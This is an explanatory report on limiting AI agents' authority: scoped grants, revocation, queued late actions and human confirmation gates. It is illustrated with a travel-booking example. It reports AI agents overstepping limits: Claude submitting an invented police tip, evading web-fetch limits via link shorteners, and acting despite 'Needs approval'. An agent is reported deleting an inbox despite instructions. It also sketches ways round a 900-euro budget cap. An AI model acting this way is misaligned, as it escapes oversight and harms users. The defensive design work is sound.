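Armesto and Kolb use the term delegation envelope for the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action belongs in it if it meets four conditions: it fits the task, it rests on acceptable information, it uses a permitted method, and it has the right authority behind it. Often the agent can't be sure of all four, so they add a threshold that rises with the severity of the action. The agent may act if

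Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R)

where R is the severity of the action and α(R) is the confidence required at that severity.

They leave the choice of α open. One simple way to set it is to compare the cost of asking Ana with the expected loss from acting wrongly. If asking costs c, an unauthorised action would lose R, and the conditions hold with probability p, acting is worthwhile when (1 − p) × R ≤ c. This gives α(R) = 1 − c/R for any loss larger than c. Suppose an interruption costs Ana the equivalent of 2 euros:

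| Action | Loss if wrong (euros) | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a fare without paying | 10 | 80% |
| Buy a fare with a 40-euro cancellation fee | 40 | 95% |
| Buy a non-refundable 850-euro fare | 850 | 99.8% |

Now suppose the agent is 97% confident that it has understood the task, 99% confident in its information, 99% confident in the method and 98% confident that it has authority. If these are independent, the chance that all four conditions hold is

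0.97 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93

The agent may reserve the fare but must ask before buying either ticket, even though none of its separate doubts exceeds 3%.

The weak point is the source of the probabilities. If the agent's own model estimates them and is overconfident, as Tomašev and colleagues say current models tend to be, the agent will pass thresholds it should fail. Armesto and Kolb describe their article as a conceptual framework and report no empirical evaluation, though they propose experiments that would count unauthorised actions and unnecessary questions separately. Until someone runs those experiments, the formula is useful for thinking about when an agent should ask, but it is a weak basis for protecting a bank account.

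### Scopes in ordinary language

Few people will write structured requests by hand. Ana can easily say "book me something sensible near the venue, and don't bother the organisers unless you have to". This covers situations she hasn't listed and conveys priorities that a form would miss. But a model has to interpret what "sensible" and "unless you have to" permit, and its interpretation may change from one day to the next.

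Even apparently firm instructions can fail to forbid something most people would see at once is wrong. During an automated test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's account quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model reached a police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted an invented tip.

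A list of prohibitions allows any action its author forgot, while a list of permitted actions blocks it. Blocking is usually the less harmful mistake when an agent acts on real websites. If the test had allowed form submissions only on a few named practice sites, the tip would never have reached the police.

Armesto and Kolb suggest measuring how much a scope depends on wording by rephrasing the request without changing its meaning and seeing how much the set of permitted actions changes. Suppose the agent reads Ana's original sentence as allowing 40 flights and a paraphrase as allowing 50, with 36 flights in both sets. The two sets contain 54 different flights in total, and 18 of them are in only one set, so the stability is 1 − 18/54, or about 0.67. A fixed price limit would score 1 on the same test. High stability isn't enough by itself, though, because a model can misread every version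 in the same way.

The most promising compromise is to let Ana state the permissions in her own words and have a model translate them into a structured grant. The model does this once, before the agent reads any outside content. Ana can then check and correct the grant, and ordinary software enforces it. Zhou and Zhang survey several systems that derive restrictions from a task description or from trusted context. One of them, Progent, requires approval before the agent can widen its policy.

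This approach can fail if the model mistranslates Ana's instructions or if a later step loses part of a correct policy. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The system records both limits correctly but then issues a credential that contains only "send mail", so the mail service validates it and delivers to anyone. Checking the translation with Ana would catch the first failure but not the second, because the policy she saw was correct.

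### Enforcing limits outside the agent

A limit in a prompt is only as reliable as the model reading it, so Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system should treat a model's decision to call a tool as a proposal, which something other than the model authorises or refuses. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases, all with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude worked around a token or fee requirement to reach data and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own web-fetching tool.

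The link-shortening cases suggest that a check outside the model should apply to a link's final destination. A filter that looks only at the address the agent submits can still miss where a shortened link leads. Similarly, a spending limit should apply to the amount that actually leaves Ana's account.

A limit is usually best enforced by the service that has the relevant information and can refuse the action. The payment company can check the amount and the payee, and the calendar company can restrict which dates the agent may read. Neither can check whether a hotel is close to the venue. A separate gateway between the agent and its tools could check more of these details, but only if the agent can't reach the services another way. If Ana has pasted her card number into the chat, the agent can pay on a website that doesn't use the gateway.

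### A refundable flight for 905 euros

On Thursday, the agent finds that the cheapest flight to Lisbon costs 905 euros and is fully refundable. Ana is asleep, and the fare may rise before she wakes up.

The agent can't tell from her request how strict the 900-euro limit is. She may well have chosen 900 because it is a round number. There is a reasonable argument for buying the ticket, since it is only 5 euros over, she can cancel it, and waiting might cost her more. But her employer might reimburse fares only up to 900 euros and reject the whole claim if she goes over.

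The grant doesn't permit the purchase in either case. Refundability reduces the loss if the agent is wrong, but it doesn't extend the agent's authority. The threshold formula gives the same answer, because although a lower loss reduces the confidence the agent needs, a 905-euro payment certainly breaks a 900-euro limit, so the probability that all four conditions hold is zero. If the agent could waive the limit whenever an excess looked small, Ana's real limit would depend on what excess the model considered small, and a dishonest seller could influence that judgment by labelling a fare "refundable".

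The agent should also not look for a way around the limit. It might try to buy two one-way tickets for 452.50 euros each, but the purchase count and the total budget would both prevent this. It could instead pay 5 euros with an airline voucher from Ana's mailbox and charge 900 to the card, which the payment company would accept because it sees only the card payment. But the purchase would still go beyond what Ana asked for if she meant the 900-euro limit to apply to the ticket's full price.

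The agent can reserve the fare without paying, if the airline offers this and the grant covers it, and send Ana a question. In a similar case, Armesto and Kolb let their example agent rebook a domestic trip by itself if the new fare adds no more than 200 (they give no currency) and the cabin stays the same. Above that amount, it has to ask.

If the payment system refuses a request because the agent lacks authority, it could return the authorization details the agent would need, as the January 2026 version of *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* allows. Ana would then see a request to pay 905 euros to one airline for one ticket, instead of a general request to raise her budget. If she agrees, the new grant should replace the old flight allowance. Under RFC 9396, the permissions in separate authorization objects add up, so leaving both in place would let the agent spend 1,805 euros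 on two flights.

Ana could also have dealt with this in advance by allowing up to 950 euros for a fare refundable in cash. Someone other than the agent would then have to confirm the refund terms. The airline is the obvious source, since the payment company normally sees a ticket's price but not its conditions.

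## Expiry and revocation: how authority ends

Ana's Friday deadline ends the agent's authority to pay, but not its access to her mail. A grant can end on a fixed date, when the task is complete, when the principal withdraws it, or when the agent changes.

### Four ways a grant can end

An expiry date is the most dependable way to end an agent's authority, because it works even if everyone has forgotten the grant. But someone has to guess beforehand how long the task will take. If the agent's authority has already expired when the airline cancels Ana's flight on Saturday, the agent can't buy her another ticket.

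Ending a grant when the task is complete fits the task better than a fixed expiry date, but someone has to decide when that is. The agent is a poor choice because it would then control how long its own authority lasts. The payment company can decide for purchases, since a limit of one flight runs out as soon as the agent buys one. The mail provider can't tell whether a trip is booked, so the agent's software would have to report completion, and the grant would still need an expiry date in case it never does.

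Revocation matters most when something has gone wrong. It is also the hardest way to end an agent's authority, because notice of it has to reach every service that accepts the agent's credentials.

A provider can replace the model behind Ana's travel agent overnight without changing the agent's name, client ID or permissions, so the change is easy to miss. The new model may interpret "something sensible" differently, or be vulnerable to tricks that didn't work on the old one. A power of attorney normally ends if the attorney dies and the document names no successor, but an AI agent's authority doesn't end by default when a provider retires its model. Surapani and colleagues include a change of model or prompt among the events that should trigger revocation.

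*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) covers replacement and two related changes, forking and rollback. If a provider forks an agent into two running copies, both might try to spend the same 900 euros. If it rolls an agent back to last week's state, the agent may have no memory of a flight it already bought.

Ending every grant at every update would be impractical, because users would have to approve the same access repeatedly. A credential could instead record the model version, and the grant could specify which permissions remain valid when the version changes. The agent might still be able to read the calendar, but not make payments until Ana or her employer approves the new version. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar existing system for tools, called ETDI, in which providers sign versioned definitions that declare the permissions each tool needs.

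### Access tokens, refresh tokens and revocation

When Ana connects her calendar, the authorization server usually issues a refresh token along with the access token. The agent can send the refresh token back to the server to get a new access token without Ana being asked again. The agent's access can therefore continue for months, even if each access token expires within an hour.

Ana can revoke that access on the calendar company's website, if the site lists her connected apps. She can also disconnect the calendar in the agent's app, and the provider should then notify the authorization server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the process for this. The provider sends the token to a revocation address and proves its identity. The server checks that it issued the token to that provider, then invalidates the token.

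The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens, because of how services check access tokens. If the token is a random string, the calendar service has to look it up at the authorization server, so it detects a revocation at the next request. If the token is signed and self-contained, the service can check it without contacting the server, so it won't detect that Ana has revoked the token unless it is notified.

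The standard method for looking up a token is introspection (RFC 7662). The service sends the token to the authorization server, which reports whether the token is active and can add details such as its scope. The service can store the answer briefly to save time, but if it stores the answer for a minute, it may accept a revoked token for up to a minute.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

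Suppose a self-contained token lasts T minutes and the service never checks whether it has been revoked. If Ana revokes access x minutes after the server issues the token, the token stays usable for another T − x minutes. This delay is at most T minutes, and it averages T/2 if the revocation is equally likely to come at any moment of the token's life.

The table compares three designs for an agent that runs all day and makes 30 requests a minute. It assumes that revocation stops the agent from renewing its token, and that look-ups are instant and their results are not stored.

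| Design | Longest use after revocation | Average | Requests made in the average case | Daily renewals or look-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 900 | 24 |
| 5-minute token | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 75 | 288 |
| Look-up at every request | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | 43,200 |

Shortening token lifetime from 60 minutes to 5 cuts the exposure by a factor of twelve and adds 264 renewals a day per agent. The added load is negligible for one agent, but for a million agents it raises the average load on the authorization server from about 280 renewals a second to about 3,300.

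The average can understate the time left on a token in the case Ana cares about most. An agent often gets a fresh token when it starts a task, and someone watching may spot a mistake almost at once. If Ana revokes access after one minute, a 60-minute token still has 59 minutes left.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers both five-minute tokens and look-ups, and concludes that the extra delay of look-ups is acceptable in most cases. Look-ups also make every service depend on the authorization server, so if that server fails, services must either refuse all agents or accept tokens they can't check. It would be sensible to look up the token for each payment and rely on short-lived tokens for reading a calendar.

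### When the revocation reaches only some services

Large systems often check permissions at gateways, which store recent permissions to save time. A revocation has to reach every gateway. RFC 7009 acknowledges that some servers may know about an invalidation while others don't.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when a revocation notice reaches a receiver but not the gateways behind it. They set up eight gateways on Amazon's cloud and two receivers that each passed revocations on to four gateways. They then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. Both receivers still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it looked successful to the sender, but 112 of 225 later calls went through and wrote files or database rows. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and again in 30 rounds on a second set of machines. No calls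 took effect when the link worked.

The experiment's design fixed the figure of 112 in advance, because the blocked receiver's gateways handled exactly 112 of the 225 calls, so the figure is not an estimate of how often revocation fails in practice. The experiment does show that an acknowledgement is poor evidence that the agent has lost access, even when the receiver has saved the notice. A smaller test used a working AI agent that chose its own next steps. With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent made after the revocation. With the fault, they allowed 344 calls, which produced 145 changes to files and databases.

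Liu, Yu and Zhang therefore count a revocation as complete only when every gateway on a fixed list confirms that it is refusing the agent and a separate check finds no forbidden changes during a set period. Ana's settings page could apply the same idea by showing "revocation sent" until the services confirm, then "access ended".

### Why revoking the token does not stop the agent

Even if the notice reaches every service, a token controls only new requests that depend on it. A service may already have accepted work that no longer needs the token. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give a counterexample to the idea that stopping an agent stops its work. Applied to Ana's hotel, it runs as follows:

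1. Ana's travel agent asks a hotel agent for a room. The hotel agent also works for her colleague Ben.
2. The hotel agent reserves a room provisionally and puts a message in a queue to confirm it later.
3. Ana cancels the task and receives an acknowledgement.
4. The authorization server revokes the travel agent's token.
5. The travel agent's program exits.
6. The queue delivers the message, and the hotel agent confirms the room.

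The acknowledgement, the revocation and the exit were all genuine, but none of them affected the message in the queue. Current standards don't guarantee that they would. Zhu and Wang note that both MCP and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, treat cancellation as a request for cooperation. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that in all six agent frameworks tested, a cancelled run could still produce its effect after the caller had learned of the cancellation.

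### A fence at every service

The remedy that Zhu and Wang propose aims for what they call root-scoped quiescence. This means that one particular grant, the "root" of the agent's authority, can no longer cause any new protected action at the services involved. It works roughly like this:

1. A permanent ledger retires the current version of Ana's grant, so nobody can issue or extend authority under it. The same step freezes the list of services involved and the list of messages in transit between them.
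2. The system identifies the outstanding work that relies on the retired version, including queued messages, scheduled jobs and provisional reservations.
3. Each service installs a fence at the last point where it can still refuse an action. From then on it rejects anything that relies on the retired version, and it issues a receipt for each relevant action it accepted earlier.
4. The system accounts for every message in transit. Each has a unique identifier and must end in exactly one way: a listed service accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired.
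5. A verifier combines signed reports from all the services and gives a verdict.

The fourth step is necessary because two services can both correctly report no outstanding work while a message is in transit between them.

The verdict is "quiescent" if the evidence is complete and the grant can't cause anything new. It is "not quiescent" if the evidence shows that some work is still live, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory. A missing answer never counts as success, however long the verifier waits. A quiescent verdict doesn't undo a booking that the hotel accepted before its fence was in place, so Ana would still have to cancel that room separately.

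Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases on a local prototype, all of which gave the expected result. The most useful comparison kept the timing constant and varied only the stopping method. The late action went through in both cases that relied on cancellation and in the one that retired the grant without a fence. It failed in both cases that added the fence, and in two more that tested a restart and an out-of-date process. A separately written checker reached the same result on all 17 records and rejected all 44 that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

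These results support the logic of the design and identify the fence as the part that stops late actions. But the prototype contacted no outside service, and its "actions" were entries in a local file. The safety proof also requires every service to list its outstanding work, install a fence and issue trustworthy receipts, and the agent must have no route around the listed services. A small hotel with a web form offers none of this, so the correct verdict for it would be "indeterminate".

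Ana can still limit the damage through a service that does cooperate. If her payment company blocks all further charges under the grant, the hotel can't collect the money that way, even if it never learns that she cancelled. She might still owe the hotel a fee for a room she didn't use.

### Revoking authority over a shared agent

Ana's company could try to solve the problem by cutting off the hotel agent and every agent below it, but that would also stop Ben's bookings. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) addresses this by revoking a single link between agents instead of an agent or a whole branch.

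Suppose the company lets Ana's and Ben's travel agents use its hotel-booking account. Both pass this permission to the same hotel agent, which passes it to a payment agent. Let G be the map of all these links, and reach(G) the set of agents that can trace their permission back to the company. If Ana withdraws the link e from her travel agent to the hotel agent, the agents that should lose the permission are

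reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where \ means "except those also in". The hotel agent and the payment agent can still trace their permission through Ben's travel agent, so the set is empty and both keep working. If Ben weren't using the hotel agent, both would lose the permission.

The opposite error can occur when the payment agent belongs to another company. If Ana's company revokes permission only for the agents in its own records, it may cut off the hotel agent but miss the payment agent, which then keeps permission it should have lost.

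Liu, Yu and Jiang tested the rule on 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a common framework for agents. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid source of authority, VERA preserved the agent, while cutting the whole branch removed it. They selected these cases because the agent had a second source, so VERA's perfect score follows largely from the rule's definition. Their survey of open-source code is better evidence that shared agents are common. Of the 47 workflow graphs they extracted, 31 contained a step with more than one parent, although a step in a program isn't always a delegation of authority.

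If Ana and Ben withdraw at the same time, a system that handles each request separately revokes nothing, because each check still counts the other person's support for the hotel agent. VERA avoids this by removing both links before it works out which agents have lost authority. Liu, Yu and Jiang sampled nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals on random graphs, and in about 21% of them, handling the withdrawals separately missed at least one agent that should have lost authority.

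The rule works only if one surviving source of authority is enough. If the company required both Ana and Ben to approve the hotel agent, losing either approval should end its permission, but the formula would let the agent keep it as long as one approval remained. VERA also doesn't specify what happens to work in progress. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, the hotel agent could finish a booking it began for Ana only if it switched that exact booking to authority that doesn't depend on her grant. Without this requirement, the agent could use Ben's continuing permission to carry on with work that Ana had cancelled.

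VERA also does not deliver the notices, and delivery is harder when agents create narrower tokens that the original issuer has no record of. According to *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), the OpenID Foundation calls revocation across chains of such tokens "largely unsolved". Short expiry times at least limit how long an unknown token can last.

### Salesloft Drift: revoking tokens in bulk

Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat agent for corporate websites, held tokens for its customers' accounts at other services. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an intruder used such tokens to export data from Salesforce, a customer-records service, from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

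That didn't fix the whole problem, because Drift also connected to other services. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the intruder had taken valid tokens for hundreds of them, including Slack and Microsoft Azure. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of accounts on 9 August, 19 days earlier. Google revoked the tokens and disabled the connection.

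Google told Cybersecurity Dive that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft could not fix everything centrally. According to CyberScoop, the company asked customers who had connected Drift with API keys, another kind of long-lived credential, to revoke and replace the keys themselves.

Five-minute access tokens would have helped little against anyone who also held the refresh tokens, because they could keep getting new access tokens until the refresh tokens expired or were revoked. The case also shows why a company needs a list of its agents' connections before anything goes wrong. Google advised customers to review every outside service connected to Drift, which is slow work for a company that has to put that list together during an emergency.

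### Forgotten grants and the cost of renewal

Some of those connections may no longer have been in use, but the published figures don't separate them from connections in daily use. RFC 7009 lists abandoned tokens among the problems revocation should solve. A user who uninstalls an app may assume its access has ended, but the grant survives unless the app's provider reports the change or the user removes the grant at the service.

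Forgotten grants can build up. Suppose Ana connects one new app a month, uses each for three months and never revokes any. After three years she has 36 live grants but uses only three. If each grant expired three months after its last use, she would have about six.

An AI agent can accidentally keep inactivity-based expiry from working. If Ana has forgotten about her AI travel agent but it still checks her calendar every hour, the calendar company sees a connection in constant use. The timer should run from the last time Ana gave the agent a task or confirmed that she still wants it. The agent's provider knows when that was, but the calendar company usually doesn't.

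Short expiry has a cost of its own when renewal requires a person. Renewing a five-minute access token takes no effort from Ana, because the software uses the refresh token. Renewing the grant itself means asking her. If she has ten connected services, the number of requests depends on how long each grant lasts:

| Each grant lasts | Requests to Ana per year |
|---|---|
| One day | 3,650 |
| 90 days | About 40 |
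| One year | 10 |

A user who gets ten renewal requests a day will probably start approving them without reading, and a grant she renews out of habit protects her little better than one that never expires. The grant should therefore last about as long as the task needs, though access tokens can be very short-lived. For example, an agent working on a trip would have access to mail and calendar until Friday, and would not request renewal if it had finished.

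Permissions can end at different times. The agent's authority to pay could end on Friday while its authority to cancel the hotel lasts until the free-cancellation deadline. If Ana fell ill the following week, she could ask the agent to cancel the room without restoring its access to her card. She could still lose the room if the agent cancelled it by mistake, so this permission needs an end date too.

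## Human confirmation: which actions need a person's yes

A grant can be narrow and up to date and still allow an expensive mistake. Ana's agent is allowed to buy one flight for at most 900 euros before Friday, and a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week meets all of those limits. If the agent asked her first, she could stop the purchase. A confirmation is a person's decision to let one particular action go ahead, and the agent has to wait for it.

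### What happens if nobody answers

People use "human in the loop" for several arrangements that protect Ana very differently. The simplest way to tell them apart is to look at what happens if she never responds:

| Arrangement | What Ana decides | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Which kinds of action the agent may take | The agent has no authority |
| Confirmation | Whether one particular action goes ahead | The action doesn't happen |
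| Notification | Nothing, since she only learns of the action | The action happens |
| Review afterwards | Whether to accept, correct or undo a finished action | The action stands |

Some designs fall between confirmation and notification. An agent might tell Ana that it will send an email in ten minutes unless she objects. This is closer to notification, because the email still goes out if she is in a meeting. It suits messages she would nearly always approve, but the agent should not buy a non-refundable ticket unless she says yes.

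A confirmation also doesn't widen the grant. When the agent asks about the 905-euro fare from the earlier example, it is asking for more authority, even if Ana agrees by pressing the usual button.

### When a question is worth the interruption

A designer could decide which actions need confirmation by comparing what a question saves on average with what it costs. As an illustration, suppose the agent asks when

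p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that Ana doesn't want the action, q is the chance that she would notice the problem if the agent asked, L is the loss if the action goes ahead anyway, and c is the loss from interrupting her. The earlier threshold for acting without asking left out q, which amounts to assuming that asking always prevents the mistake.

Suppose p is 1%, q is 50%, and an interruption costs Ana 0.50 euros' worth of attention:

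| Action | Loss if unwanted (euros) | Value of asking (euros) | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a calendar entry | 5 | 0.025 | No |
| Buy a 600-euro fare with a 40-euro cancellation fee | 40 | 0.20 | No |
| Buy a 600-euro non-refundable fare | 600 | 3.00 | Yes |

With these figures, the agent should ask before doing anything that could cost Ana more than 100 euros. The two fares have the same price, but only the nonrefundable one needs her confirmation, because L is what she can't get back. The agent should notify her when it books the refundable fare, so that she can cancel it in time. L should also include losses that don't appear on a card statement. An email is free to send, but a wrong one to her manager could do more harm than a wasted fare.

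The result depends on q as much as on p. If Ana would catch only 5% of mistakes, checking the 600-euro fare would be worth 0.30 euros, less than the interruption costs. The purchase would still have an expected loss of 6 euros, so the designer would need a clearer question or a different safeguard. Since q tends to fall as people answer more prompts, an unnecessary question about a calendar entry can also make Ana less likely to catch a mistake when she is later asked about the fare.

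Small actions can still be worth checking as a batch. Checking one calendar entry is worth 0.025 euros, so checking forty is worth 1 euro. A single look at the whole list could pay for itself if Ana would still spot half the mistakes in it.

The rule works best for ordinary errors, where p can be estimated from the agent's past record. It works badly if someone has hijacked the agent, because the attacker chooses the action and wants it to look routine. A hijacked agent also should not be trusted to estimate p. Some actions, such as paying a new recipient or sending documents to an unfamiliar address, should therefore always require confirmation, regardless of the calculation.

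### Each action, the plan, checkpoints or the end

Booking a trip can take an agent dozens of clicks, and Ana could confirm its work at several points.

Confirming every click would catch mistakes early, but it would take Ana about as much work as booking the trip herself. Approving a plan is much quicker, and it catches misunderstandings before they do any damage. She might notice, for example, that the agent has her arriving on the day the conference ends. But a plan can't include a fare the agent hasn't found yet, and the agent may not follow the plan correctly. Checking only at the end works for a draft or a shopping basket, which Ana can still change, but not for an email the agent has already sent.

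In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied checkpoints placed partway through a task. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents. People usually looked at the final result, searched the history from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check. The most common mistake was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case, the activity list showed a click on 4 July but the screenshot showed 9 July, so a user who approved the list would have approved the wrong date.

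The researchers used this pattern to model how long each part of the process takes and how likely the agent is to get each step right. An algorithm then works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimise the user's expected time.

In an eight-step shopping task, the time a checkpoint saves depends on where the agent makes a mistake. Each step takes 20 seconds, as in the study. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, it has to redo steps 2 to 8, which takes 140 seconds. With a checkpoint after step 4, it redoes only steps 2 to 4, which takes 60 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 7, the agent redoes two steps either way.

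In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Intermediate checkpoints cut the average time per task from about 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%. They cut the time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time, because participants had fewer steps to think about. Thirty-nine participants preferred the checkpoints and seven preferred to check at the end.

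The time saving would probably be smaller with a more reliable agent. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake. The researchers set the shopping agent's accuracy at 87.5% per step, so it would make at least one mistake in about 66% of eight-step tasks. At 99% per step, that share falls to about 8%, and in the other 92% an extra checkpoint only takes up the user's time.

The model also measures only time, so a wrong click and a wrong purchase count the same if they take equally long to fix. Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. For Ana's trip, the agent should check the dates with her before it compares hotels, to save time, and ask again just before it pays, to protect her money.

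### An instruction to ask is not a gate

Confirmation also requires a mechanism that makes the agent stop at the chosen point. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

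Her instruction, like a spending limit in a prompt, worked only if the model followed it. With an enforced gate, the software that carries out deletions holds each request until the user answers, and the agent has no other way to delete mail. Similarly, a stop button should cut off the agent's access to its tools instead of sending it another message.

A confirmation requirement also has to cover every route to the same result. If Ana's mail software asks before the agent deletes a message but lets it create filters freely, the agent could set up a filter that deletes everything from the conference organisers.

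### How current products ask

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents. Twelve of the systems try to reduce the work for users, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language. Eleven express rules formally, so software can check them for errors. Twelve enforce the rules through ordinary code or the user's own decision rather than a model's judgement. None of the 21 does all three.

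They also tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. The agents tended towards one of two extremes, either asking the user very often or leaving decisions to a model with little explanation or user control.

ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, which gives the model a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions at all. The model freely opened Gmail in this mode, though chat mode had required permission for it. Codex could pass approvals to an automated reviewer. The user could turn this on or off, but only for all the tools in a session at once.

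Claude sometimes acted without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". In one test it created an email draft, and the browser's technical log showed that the software had marked the request as not needing approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to require approval for every action.

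Skipping a question about a draft is reasonable, since the user can throw the draft away. But the label "Needs approval" is a problem because someone who chooses it may give the agent access to more sensitive tools, expecting it to ask before using them. Michael and Roesner could only observe these products from outside, and their makers may have changed them since.

The frequent prompts seem to conflict with an earlier review of nine agents by Zhou and colleagues, who found in 2025 that confirmation was exceedingly rare. This may be partly because the two teams tested different products, but they also looked for different things. Michael and Roesner checked whether an agent asks before it uses a tool, while Zhou and colleagues checked whether it asks if its work so far is correct. Ana could approve access to her calendar, the airline's website and her card without the agent ever asking whether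 it has the right week.

### Tying approval to what the person saw

Suppose Ana approves an 850-euro flight, and the agent then uses her approval to buy a different one. To prevent this, a system has to tie her approval to the details she saw, so that the approval becomes invalid if any of them changes.

EU law already requires a version of this for most online payments. Under the second Payment Services Directive and its technical standards, Ana's bank must show her the amount and the payee. Her approval produces a code that is valid only for those details. Banks may skip this step for some low-risk payments, including many of up to 30 euros, which is consistent with asking only when the possible loss is large enough. The code doesn't cover the travel dates, so it can't prevent the purchase of a ticket for the wrong week.

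**Approval on a separate device.** An agent that controls Ana's browser may be able to press "Allow" itself. Moving the question to her phone prevents this, as long as the agent doesn't control the phone too. The OpenID Foundation's Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) standard is one way to do this. The agent's provider sends a request to the authorization server, which asks Ana on her phone and issues a token to the provider if she agrees. She doesn't need a browser open, so the agent can ask while she is away from her computer.

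CIBA lets the requester include a short message, such as a transaction code, for Ana to compare across the two screens. But the requester writes that message, so a hijacked agent might be able to influence it. The phone should instead show details from the airline.

**Signed mandates for purchases.** The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties Ana's approval to the merchant's record of the order. Google developed the protocol and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. Version 0.2 came out on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Two FIDO working groups are continuing to develop the protocol as a standard.

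AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification, has one mode for purchases when the user is present and another for when she isn't. If Ana is present, a purchase works roughly like this:

1. The agent chooses a flight, and the airline returns a signed record of the checkout.
2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate for the airline and a payment mandate for the company that supplies Ana's payment credentials. A hash ties both to the airline's record.
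3. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a payment app, shows Ana the order and the payment. She approves them, and the app signs the mandates.
4. The payment company checks its mandate and gives the agent a credential for this purchase.
5. The airline checks that the hash in its mandate matches the checkout it created, then takes the payment and returns a receipt.

If the airline adds a 60-euro baggage fee after step 3, the hash no longer matches and Ana has to approve the new total. The trusted surface must not use a language model, because the protocol's designers treat the agent as a possible attacker. Otherwise, the agent could describe a 1,400-euro seat as an 850-euro one on the screen where Ana approves it.

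According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout can often replace this process, since Ana sees the final order in both. The mandates add better evidence because, in a dispute, the signed records and receipts can establish what was on the screen. Merchants and payment companies can also accept signatures from a list of trusted agent providers under the protocol. In that case, the evidence is only as reliable as the provider's own record of what Ana approved.

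If Ana won't be present, she signs "open" mandates with constraints, such as a maximum price. The agent later uses its own key to sign a "closed" mandate for a particular order, and the airline and the payment company check the order against her constraints. Google's example is an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. Although the protocol calls both "mandates", an open mandate is a grant and not a confirmation, because Ana never sees the order before the agent places it. Its safety depends on how well she sets the limits.

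To prevent an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases, the specification forbids it to present another until it receives a rejection of the previous one. A hijacked agent could ignore this rule, so the payment company would also need to track which mandates the agent has already used.

### Asking a question the person can answer

A secure approval screen helps little if Ana can't judge the request it shows. *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, guidance from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, recommends prompts only where people can tell whether a feature is useful to them and how someone could abuse it. Most people understand what a website could do with their camera, for example, but not why a list of their installed fonts could help identify them.

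"Allow the agent to use the booking tool?" is a poor question by this standard because Ana can't tell from it what the agent will buy. "Pay TAP 850 euros for a non-refundable flight to Lisbon on 9 March?" gives her the facts she needs, and she can check the date against the conference programme.

The guidance also suggests replacing some prompts with a choice the user would make anyway. When a website needs a file, the browser opens a file picker, and the website receives only the file the user selects. In the same way, Ana's agent could show her three flights with their dates and cancellation terms. If the screen makes clear that picking a flight will buy the ticket, her choice is also her approval, and the agent doesn't need to ask "Are you sure?" She is also more likely to notice a wrong date while comparing flights than while looking for the button that closes a prompt.

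### Loosening confirmation in stages: Utah's prescription pilot

An agent might need closer checking at first than after hundreds of successful tasks. A medical pilot in Utah takes this approach. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported for Becker's Hospital Review that the state had allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to write first-time acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review:

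| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Review every prescription after the system issues it |
| 3 | Later patients | Review a sample of prescriptions afterwards |

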